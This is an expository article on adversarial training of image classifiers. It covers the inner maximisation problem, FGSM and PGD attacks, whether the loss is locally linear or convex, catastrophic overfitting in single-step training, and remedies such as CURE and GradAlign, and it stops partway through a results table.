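# Local linearity and local convexity of the loss in adversarial training

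## The inner maximisation and why it needs a model of the loss

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, most often image classifiers, to give the right answer even when someone has deliberately altered the input. A change too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier mislabel an image it would otherwise get right. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and adversarial training generates them during training and fits the network to them. Most of the computation goes into finding, for each training image, the alteration that increases the network's error the most. Faster versions of the method skip most of that search by assuming something about how the error varies around the image, and researchers disagree about what to assume.

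A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. These scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the cross-entropy loss compares the probabilities with the correct class y:

ℓ(x) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class almost all the probability, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards zero. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of log 10, about 2.3. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average loss small.

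An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ that an attacker adds to x to raise the loss. Its size must be limited, since otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The limit is usually a bound on a norm, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the perturbations that satisfy it form the perturbation ball of radius ε. This ball is round for the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) and a box with sides of length 2ε for the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any coordinate).

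Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072, and each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The standard ℓ∞ radius is ε = 8/255, about 3% of that range. *VanillaBench* (2026), which draws on the public leaderboard RobustBench, counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at this radius and 20 at the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. A perturbation at a corner of the ℓ∞ box changes all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255, so its Euclidean length is ε√d ≈ 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius.

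### The objective and its inner problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of adversarial training in one formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches the perturbation ball around one input for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is continuously differentiable, its gradient with respect to the weights at the maximising δ gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. A training step therefore only has to find δ, add it to the image, and make an ordinary weight update there. Real networks don't meet the smoothness condition and real searches find only approximate maximisers, but Mądry and colleagues found that the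 worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

A weak search for δ underestimates the worst-case loss, because every δ in the ball gives a loss no higher than the true maximum. Training can then reduce this estimate without reducing the true maximum.

Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that computing the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete. That paper covers the verification of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The maximisation must also be solved separately for each image, because it is inside the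 average over the data, and the solution changes whenever the weights do.

The standard approximate method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image, or at a random point in the ball, and repeats

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)) ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the input, α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π brings δ back into the ball if it has left. For the box, Π simply clips each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε. For the ℓ2 ball, Π shrinks the vector, and the step follows the gradient itself in place of its sign. (The method climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name is descent on the negative loss.) On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2/255 at radius 8/255.

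PGD is slow because each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate that with N steps per image, an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes roughly N times as much computation as in ordinary training. Computing the perturbation from a single gradient takes this down to about twice as much, with one backward pass for the perturbation and one for the weights. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) timed both approaches on CIFAR-10, training the same 18-layer network for 100 epochs. Training took 6,954 seconds with PGD and 1,996 seconds with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient.

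PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum, because the loss is in general not concave in δ, but it does well in practice. Mądry and colleagues explored the inner problem by experiment and found the structure of its local maxima surprisingly tractable. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) provides some theory for a narrow case. It proves that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps, with high probability, for a very wide two-layer network with random weights, a squared loss and a small ℓ2 ball. Because the weights are random, the result describes the start of training, and the local maximum need not be the highest one.

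Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a gauge of how far a search has got. For the ℓ∞ box it is

c = ε‖∇ℓ(x + δ)‖₁ − δ · ∇ℓ(x + δ),

which is never negative. It reaches zero if the gradient vanishes at a point inside the box, or if δ already sits at the corner that the signs of the gradient there point to. A perturbation can pass this test and still miss a higher loss elsewhere. Even so, low values late in training went with better robustness. Early in training they did not help: when Wang and colleagues replaced the first 20 epochs of PGD with the much weaker FGSM, the final network was more robust. How accurately one has to solve the inner problem is therefore partly an empirical matter.

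### Slope and curvature

One gradient gives the slope of the loss at a single point. To pick a perturbation from that alone, a method has to assume something about the rest of the ball, and the second-order Taylor expansion is the natural place to write the assumption down:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the input gradient, the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the d input coordinates, and H is the input Hessian, the d × d matrix of second derivatives. Andriushchenko and Flammarion omit the ½ from the expansion, which doesn't affect their argument. For a CIFAR-10 image, g has 3,072 entries and takes one backward pass to compute, while H has over nine million entries. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along 3,072 perpendicular directions, and each can be positive, negative or zero.

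The loss is locally linear if the first two terms of its Taylor expansion come close to the true value everywhere in the ball. The longer δ is, the less curvature this permits. At a corner of the 8/255 box, ‖δ‖₂² is about 3, so a curvature of 1 in that direction adds about 1.5 to the loss, which is large compared with the loss of 2.3 from blind guessing. At the edge of the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, the same curvature adds 0.125.

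Convexity is a condition on the shape of the loss and puts no limit on how strongly it bends. A function f is convex over the ball if, for any two points u and v in it and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λu + (1−λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1−λ)f(v),

so that a straight line between two points of the graph never passes below the graph. A concave function satisfies the reverse inequality. For a function with continuous second derivatives there is an equivalent test: it is convex over the ball exactly when H has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the ball, and concave exactly when H has no positive one. Most functions of many variables are neither, since they curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

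To picture the cases in one dimension, let t run from −1 to 1 along a line through the image, with the image at t = 0.

- A linear loss, such as 0.1t, is a straight ramp. The slope at the centre identifies the higher end, and that end is the maximum.
- A concave loss, such as 0.5t − t², is a hill. It peaks at t = 0.25, and someone who follows the slope all the way to t = 1 ends up lower than the starting point.
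- A convex loss, such as 0.1t + t² − 0.2t³, is a valley. Its maximum is at one of the ends, but the slope at the centre can point to the wrong one. In this example it points right, where the loss reaches 0.9, while the left end reaches 1.1.

The Hessian test for convexity can give the wrong answer for ReLU networks. Their logits are piecewise linear functions of the input (*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, 2019), so the loss has kinks where the linear pieces meet, and it has no second derivative there. For example, −|t| has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its peak, so it passes the test at almost every point, yet it is concave. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) notes that the loss of a ReLU network is likewise not convex in the input, even though its input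 Hessian has no negative eigenvalue almost everywhere.

### Convex in what, and for which purpose

The inner maximisation fixes the weights and varies the input, so the relevant property is convexity in the input. The common statement that a neural network's loss is not convex refers to the weights, and a loss can be convex in the input without being convex in the weights. For example, a two-layer network with no activation function has logits W₂W₁x. Its cross-entropy loss is convex in x because the logits are linear in x, but it is not convex in the weights because W₁ and W₂ multiply each other.

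A convex loss can still be hard to maximise over the ball. Convexity makes minimisation easy, since every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, but the inner problem is a maximisation, for which concavity would be the helpful property. Convexity does guarantee that some maximum lies at an extreme point of the ball, which for the box means a corner. The CIFAR-10 box has 2^3072 corners, and many of them can be local maxima at once.

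Maximising a convex function is computationally hard in general. *A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization* (Han, Li and Li, 2026) reviews the known results. Maximising a convex quadratic over a polytope (a region with flat sides) is NP-hard even if the function varies along only two directions, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for general convex maximisation gets within a constant factor of the optimum. The problem is also NP-hard over a box. *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2018) uses the fact that Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph in two so that as many edges as possible run between the halves, amounts to maximising a convex quadratic over a box. Its main theorem is that deciding whether a function is convex over a box is strongly NP-hard, even for polynomials of degree three. A claim that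 a trained network's loss is convex over its perturbation balls will therefore usually rest on samples or on special structure.

### When training fails, and how to tell

Single-step training, which computes each perturbation from one gradient, is prone to a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through a run that seemed healthy, while it still appears to resist the single-step attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a run in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

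The training attack can fail without any sign of it, so researchers evaluate the trained network with stronger attacks. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the attack finds no perturbation in the ball that leads to a wrong label. A weak attack therefore makes the network look more robust than it is. PGD with many steps and several random starting points is a common choice. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use 50 steps and 10 restarts.

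Even PGD can be too weak, so robustness figures that rest on it alone deserve some suspicion. When p_y is very close to 1, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks almost to nothing, and rounding can turn it into an exact zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to deal with this and with badly chosen step sizes. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one on the cross-entropy loss and one on a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled, with two attacks of different design, FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For SSAT, a single-step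 method, Pan and Yao measured 51.5% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack.

### Three models of the loss

A fast method has to assume something about the loss in the part of the ball it never evaluates. The oldest assumption is that the loss is nearly linear there, so the gradient at x is enough to find the maximum in a single FGSM step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion assume this and train networks in a way that keeps it true. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, make the weaker assumption that the loss is convex over the ball once training is under way, which places the maximum on the boundary. They fall back on linearity where convexity fails. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, assume neither linearity nor convexity. The loss may curve upwards or downwards along the direction of attack,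 and if it curves downwards, a full-length step can overshoot the peak, so they estimate the curvature during training and use it to set the step length.

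## The case for treating the loss as locally linear

If the loss is linear over the perturbation ball, the inner maximisation can be solved by hand. Only the term g·δ in ℓ(x) + g·δ depends on the perturbation, so it is enough to find the δ in the ball that maximises g·δ.

### The best step on a linear loss

Hölder's inequality gives the answer for every ℓp norm. It bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their norms:

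g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm, so no perturbation in the ball can raise a linear loss by more than ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For p > 1, the perturbation with coordinates

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

reaches this bound. When p = ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, which leaves δ = ε · sign(g) and a gain of ε‖g‖₁. This is the FGSM step, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced and named. When p = 2, the best perturbation is εg/‖g‖₂ and the gain is ε‖g‖₂. For the ℓ1 ball, the attacker spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest slope.

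If the loss gradient is g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, FGSM adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to the input and raises the linear loss by 0.45. The ℓ2 step adds about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) and raises it by 0.32. FGSM changes the third coordinate as much as the first, though the slope there is one sixth as large, because the ℓ∞ constraint limits each coordinate separately.

FGSM still works when the loss is only approximately linear. Suppose the linearity error, the absolute gap between the true loss and its first-order approximation, is at most η everywhere in the ball. Then FGSM reaches a loss of at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − η, and no perturbation gets above ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + η, so the single step falls short of the true maximum by at most 2η.

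FGSM can even be exact on a curved loss. In logistic regression with labels y = ±1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). It bends, but it depends on x only through w·x, so the worst perturbation in the box is always −εy · sign(w). The worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

and one can minimise it directly, with no search at all. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made 1.6% errors on clean images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25.

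*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) proved that the ℓ2 step is optimal in a stronger sense. In its game, an attacker and a defender each add a perturbation of length at most ε at the same time, and the attacker wins if a linear approximation of the classifier then gives a different label. The gradient step is the attacker's best reply to every such defence. The proof needs data points to lie at least 2ε away from any bend in the decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels. Pal and Vidal consider this reasonable for ReLU networks because the bends have no volume. That argument seems insufficient, since the strips of width 2ε around the bends do have volume, and a large network can have many bends.

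### Many small changes in high dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the linear behavior of deep networks, not from their extreme nonlinearity, which was a common guess at the time. They started from a single linear unit w·x with n inputs. If an attacker adds ε · sign(w) to x, the output grows by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn, where m is the average absolute value of a weight. Because ε, the limit on the change to each input, does not depend on n, the change in the output grows with n.

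CIFAR-10 images have n = 3,072 input dimensions. Let ε be 8/255 and let every weight be 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one coordinate by ε then moves the output by about 0.0003, and changing all of them in the right direction moves it by 0.96. Changes with random signs typically move it by only 0.017, about 55 times less, because most of them cancel. This is why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail on an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Holding the average weight magnitude m fixed as n grows overstates the effect, since weights usually shrink roughly as 1/√n to keep the output on the same scale. Even with this shrinkage, the aligned changes add up to order ε√n.

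Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks, though not linear, are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". Designers favour ReLUs and maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions) because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. On the MNIST handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.25 made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for one image, the logits were visibly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

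They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response to a class falls with distance from a centre. It misclassified 55.4% of FGSM images, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. When a shallow linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF and maxout networks.

These results show that the gradient at the image points in a harmful direction and that the direction stays harmful for some distance. They don't show that the first-order approximation is accurate, because an ordinary network is so fragile that an attack can succeed even if the loss it reaches is far below the maximum.

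### Proofs for random networks

For networks with random weights, near-linearity is a theorem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j ψ(w_j · x),

whose sign gives the predicted class. It has k hidden units with activation function ψ. They drew each coordinate of each w_j independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/d, and each a_j independently as +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has length √d, so its coordinates are typically of size one.

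With high probability, both the output f(x) and the length of its gradient are then of order one. If ψ is smooth, the largest curvature of f is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore barely changes until the perturbation is nearly as long as the input, but a step of constant length is enough to flip the sign of f. The ratio of that step's length to the input's is of order 1/√d, or about 2% at CIFAR-10 dimensions, ignoring the constant.

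ReLU networks need a different proof because they have no second derivative at their kinks. Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly, using the fact that a small move switches few hidden units on or off. Their ReLU theorem requires a width k between about d log² d and exp(d^0.24). In their simulations with one hidden layer, a step along the gradient flipped the sign of the network's output for every sampled input once d and k exceeded 50.

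Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They again assumed independent Gaussian weights, with a variance of one over the width of the preceding layer, and required the narrowest layer not to be too narrow compared with the widest. The relative size of the perturbation is again of order 1/√d. Some limit on depth is necessary because, as they proved, a random network with at least d³ layers and suitable widths is likely to be almost constant over the whole sphere of inputs, and so to have no adversarial examples.

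Others have since relaxed the conditions. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width by proving near-linearity only along the gradient direction. That is enough to find an adversarial example but not to solve the inner maximisation, since the loss could be higher in another direction. For convolutional networks, the kind most often used on images, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) showed that adversarial examples exist when the weights are random, but did not give a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then proved that one gradient step finds them with probability at least 0.95. Their theorem covers smooth activations but not ReLU.

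Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the one-step result to trained two-layer ReLU networks, provided that the weights of each hidden unit stay within a distance of order 1/√k of their random starting values. The theorem holds for any training method, so it implies that adversarial training that moves the weights this little cannot produce a robust network. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further. The proofs therefore provide little information about networks that adversarial training has made robust, and the local linearity of the loss in those networks has to be measured.

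### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Ordinary trained networks are much less linear than random ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a ReLU network along a given line. They found many pieces on the line from an image to its FGSM example, more than on random lines. Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found an average error of more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks, with PGD or DiffAI, had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance.

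Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already measured the curvature of the loss itself. They started with an 18-layer network trained normally on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool. This iterative attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Starting from a trained network let them isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They repeated the experiment on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 10 epochs of adversarial training.

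To get at the eigenvalues of the input Hessian without computing all nine million entries, they used finite differences of the gradient:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h.

A finite h also captures the change in slope at the kinks of a ReLU network, which an exact Hessian does not. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the sorted eigenvalues over 100 random test images. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were small. Adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones on both data sets.

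If the loss has become nearly linear, a single attack step should do almost as well as many. A test of this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255 gave the following accuracies under attack:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (ℓ∞) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, FGSM failed on more than a third of the images that 20-step PGD could get misclassified. After fine-tuning, the difference between the two attacks was 4.1 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence for the linear model, although the radius was half the usual 8/255. Doubling the radius doubles the first-order term of the Taylor expansion and quadruples the second-order term, so the approximation should be worse at the usual radius.

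### How curvature shortens the distance to an error

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also worked out why curvature should matter for robustness. They considered a classifier with two classes that makes an error once the loss reaches a threshold t, and they assumed that the second-order Taylor expansion is accurate. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the remaining margin, ν ≥ 0 the largest eigenvalue of H, and u its unit eigenvector. The length of the smallest perturbation r* that causes an error then satisfies

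(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1),

with all lengths in the ℓ2 norm.

A perturbation of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να², and setting this equal to c and solving for α gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from moving along u in the uphill direction until the loss reaches the threshold. If the slope stays the same, more upward curvature brings the nearest error closer. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the lower bound falls from 1 in the limit of zero curvature to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24.

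The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average of |g·u|/‖g‖ was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, while two random directions would give about 0.02. This alignment helps the linear model because, if g lies exactly along u, the ℓ2 gradient step maximises both the first-order and the second-order term, so a method without a curvature term still gives the right perturbation. This argument is only suggestive for the ℓ∞ box, because the FGSM step generally points in a different direction from g.

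Low curvature might still be a side effect of adversarial training, with the robustness coming from something else. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues dropped the adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. Averaging over many directions is expensive, and since only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient points towards the largest, they used one direction. CURE minimises

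ℓ(x) + μ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned ordinary networks this way for 20 epochs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies on clean images and under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
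| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN at ε = 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 0.9% for ordinary training and a published figure of 33% for adversarial training. Computing CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack needs around ten.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call these results comparable to adversarial training, which is a little generous given gaps of 4 to 7 points. They suggest that effects beyond the second order or poorly tuned settings may explain the gaps. Still, CURE raised robust accuracy from 0% to 36% without training on adversarial examples, which is strong evidence that low curvature is a cause of robustness. They also checked that CURE had not merely made the gradients useless to an attacker. On the larger network, 100-step PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%,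 and SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, left it at 44.5%. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the true robust accuracy may be somewhat lower.

### Why a linear loss can be fragile or robust

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity for the vulnerability of neural networks, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that robust networks are more linear. Both can be right, because linearity doesn't determine the slope. A linear loss rises by ε‖g‖₁ at the worst corner of the box, which can be large or small depending on the gradient g.

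A linear loss is easy to attack optimally, but it is robust only if its slope is small. For example, a two-class CIFAR-10 classifier makes an error when its loss on an image exceeds log 2, about 0.69. If the loss starts at 0.1 and is perfectly linear, and ε is 8/255, then an average slope of 0.003 per coordinate gives a worst-case loss of 0.39, and the prediction stays correct. An average slope of 0.03 gives a worst-case loss of about 3.0, and the classifier is confidently wrong. FGSM finds the exact maximum in both cases.

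The two papers also concern different regions. Goodfellow and colleagues were concerned with units that keep responding in the same way far from the data. They pointed out that a purely linear classifier cannot be flat around each training image and still give different images different labels, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. A robust network therefore needs nonlinearity to change from one label to another, but its loss can still be nearly linear, with a gentle slope, inside each perturbation ball.

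All the favourable measurements come from networks trained on multi-step attacks or with a penalty on nonlinearity. Single-step training uses neither, yet it relies on linearity while the weights are still changing. It also evaluates the loss at only one perturbed point per image, so the loss can become nonlinear elsewhere in the ball without raising the training loss.

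## How the linear approximation fails in single-step training

A single bend in the loss is enough to defeat FGSM. Take an input with one coordinate, x = 0, which an attacker can move by at most ε = 1. Let the margin, the correct class's logit minus the other class's, be

m(x) = 2 − 4x + 8·max(0, x − 0.5),

and let the loss be log(1 + exp(−m(x))). The max term is a ReLU that switches on at x = 0.5, so the margin falls until that point and then rises again. The slope of the loss at x = 0 is 0.477, and FGSM therefore takes a full step to the right.

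| x | Linear prediction | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.127 |

The linear approximation underestimates the loss until about x = 0.65, slightly past the kink, and overestimates it after that. The loss within the ball is highest at the kink. The full step overshoots the kink and ends where the loss equals its starting value, although half a step in the same direction would have reached the maximum.

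### Why training can produce such a surface

Single-step training evaluates the perturbed loss only at x = 1. Without the ReLU term, the margin there would be −2 and the loss 2.127. Training can reduce this loss to 0.127 either by removing the slope, which makes the network robust, or by adding the ReLU term, which leaves a loss of 0.693 at x = 0.5. Doubling both the slope and the ReLU term raises the loss at x = 0.5 to 2.127 without changing the training loss.

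Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that, if a network is flexible enough, the single-step objective has at least two kinds of global minimum. In the first kind, no perturbation in the ball causes a high loss. In the second, which they call degenerate, some perturbations do, but the linear approximation is too poor to find them. Training can reach the second kind because the weights determine the attack as well as the prediction.

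The argument proves that bad minima exist, but not that training ends up in them. To check whether it does, Tramèr and colleagues examined an Inception v3 network after single-step adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their single-step attack aimed for the class the network considered least likely. On average, it reached 19% of the loss found by an iterative attack on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient norm was higher after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface had not simply become flat. Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, caused 36.3% errors on the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed from its own gradient.

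### The fall in gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion asked in 2020 when FGSM solves the inner maximisation well. It is exact if the input gradient is constant over the perturbation ball, so they measured how far the gradient turns. Their gradient alignment is the average of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

over images x and random points η drawn uniformly from the box. A constant gradient is more than FGSM needs. Because FGSM uses only the signs, it finds the maximum whenever each coordinate of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the box.

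They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tracked it on the test set. Alignment was already 0.85 with random weights. For about the first 22 epochs, FGSM raised the loss nearly as much as PGD did, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM and PGD perturbations, which had pointed in similar directions, became nearly perpendicular.

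Andriushchenko and Flammarion explained the high starting value by proving that a very wide convolutional network with one layer and random weights has an alignment of at least 0.5 at any radius, and close to 1 at small radii. The linear approximation is therefore good at the start of single-step training, and something later in training makes it less accurate.

To see what that might be, they trained a convolutional network with a single layer of four 3 × 3 filters at ε = 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as the deep network. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies small differences between neighbouring pixels. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

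The mathematics of a network with one filter explains why noise-sensitive filters do this. Let a_i be 1 if the ReLU at image patch i is on for the clean image and 0 if it is off, let b_i be the same for the noisy image, and let u_i be the outgoing weight. Then

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)) = Σ u_i² a_i b_i / √(Σ u_i² a_i · Σ u_i² b_i).

Most of the Laplace filter's ReLUs were inactive on clean images, but with a little random noise, nearly half were active. If the outgoing weights are equal and the share of active ReLUs rises from 2% to 50%, the cosine between the gradients with and without noise cannot exceed 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2.

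So the collapse does not require depth or a huge number of weights. It is less clear whether a few filters also cause it in deep networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for such filters but did not find any.

### Do random starts help by shortening the step?

Wong and colleagues had found that FGSM training often survives if each attack starts from a random point η in the box:

δ = Π(η + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + η))), with α = 1.25ε.

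They suggested that the network benefits from training on perturbations from throughout the box, not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training doesn't require that variety.

They proposed instead that random starts help because they make the perturbation shorter. The expected squared length is

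d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)),

which for α = 1.25ε gives a typical length of 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for FGSM. At ε = 8/255, this is as long as a plain FGSM step of size 7/255. A shorter perturbation leaves less room for curvature. When they trained with plain FGSM steps of 7/255, robust accuracy was 45.4%. Random starts gave 45.6% and full-length FGSM steps 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping, which keeps a network from before the collapse.

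Random starts also only raise the radius at which FGSM training fails. Plain FGSM training worked up to a radius of 6/255, and random starts raised this limit to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

The step-length explanation is probably incomplete. With a random start, the gradient is taken at x + η, so the linear approximation has to hold from there to the final point, and that distance is still typically 0.95ε√d. The success of N-FGSM is harder to explain this way. It draws η from a box twice as wide and does not clip the result, so its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as those of FGSM. Yet Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, measured 27.1% robust accuracy for N-FGSM at 16/255, a radius at which FGSM with ordinary random starts collapsed to zero. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko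 and Flammarion themselves found that training collapsed with random starts (0.1% robust accuracy) but not without them (20.6%), though they did not repeat that experiment with other random seeds.

### GradAlign

If the collapse comes from a loss of alignment, then keeping alignment high should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to FGSM training, which they called GradAlign:

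λ · E[1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))].

It depends only on the direction of the gradients, not their length, so a network can keep a steep loss without being penalized. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Data and radius | FGSM | FGSM, random start | FGSM + GradAlign | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.0% |
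| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 9.9% | 33.2% |
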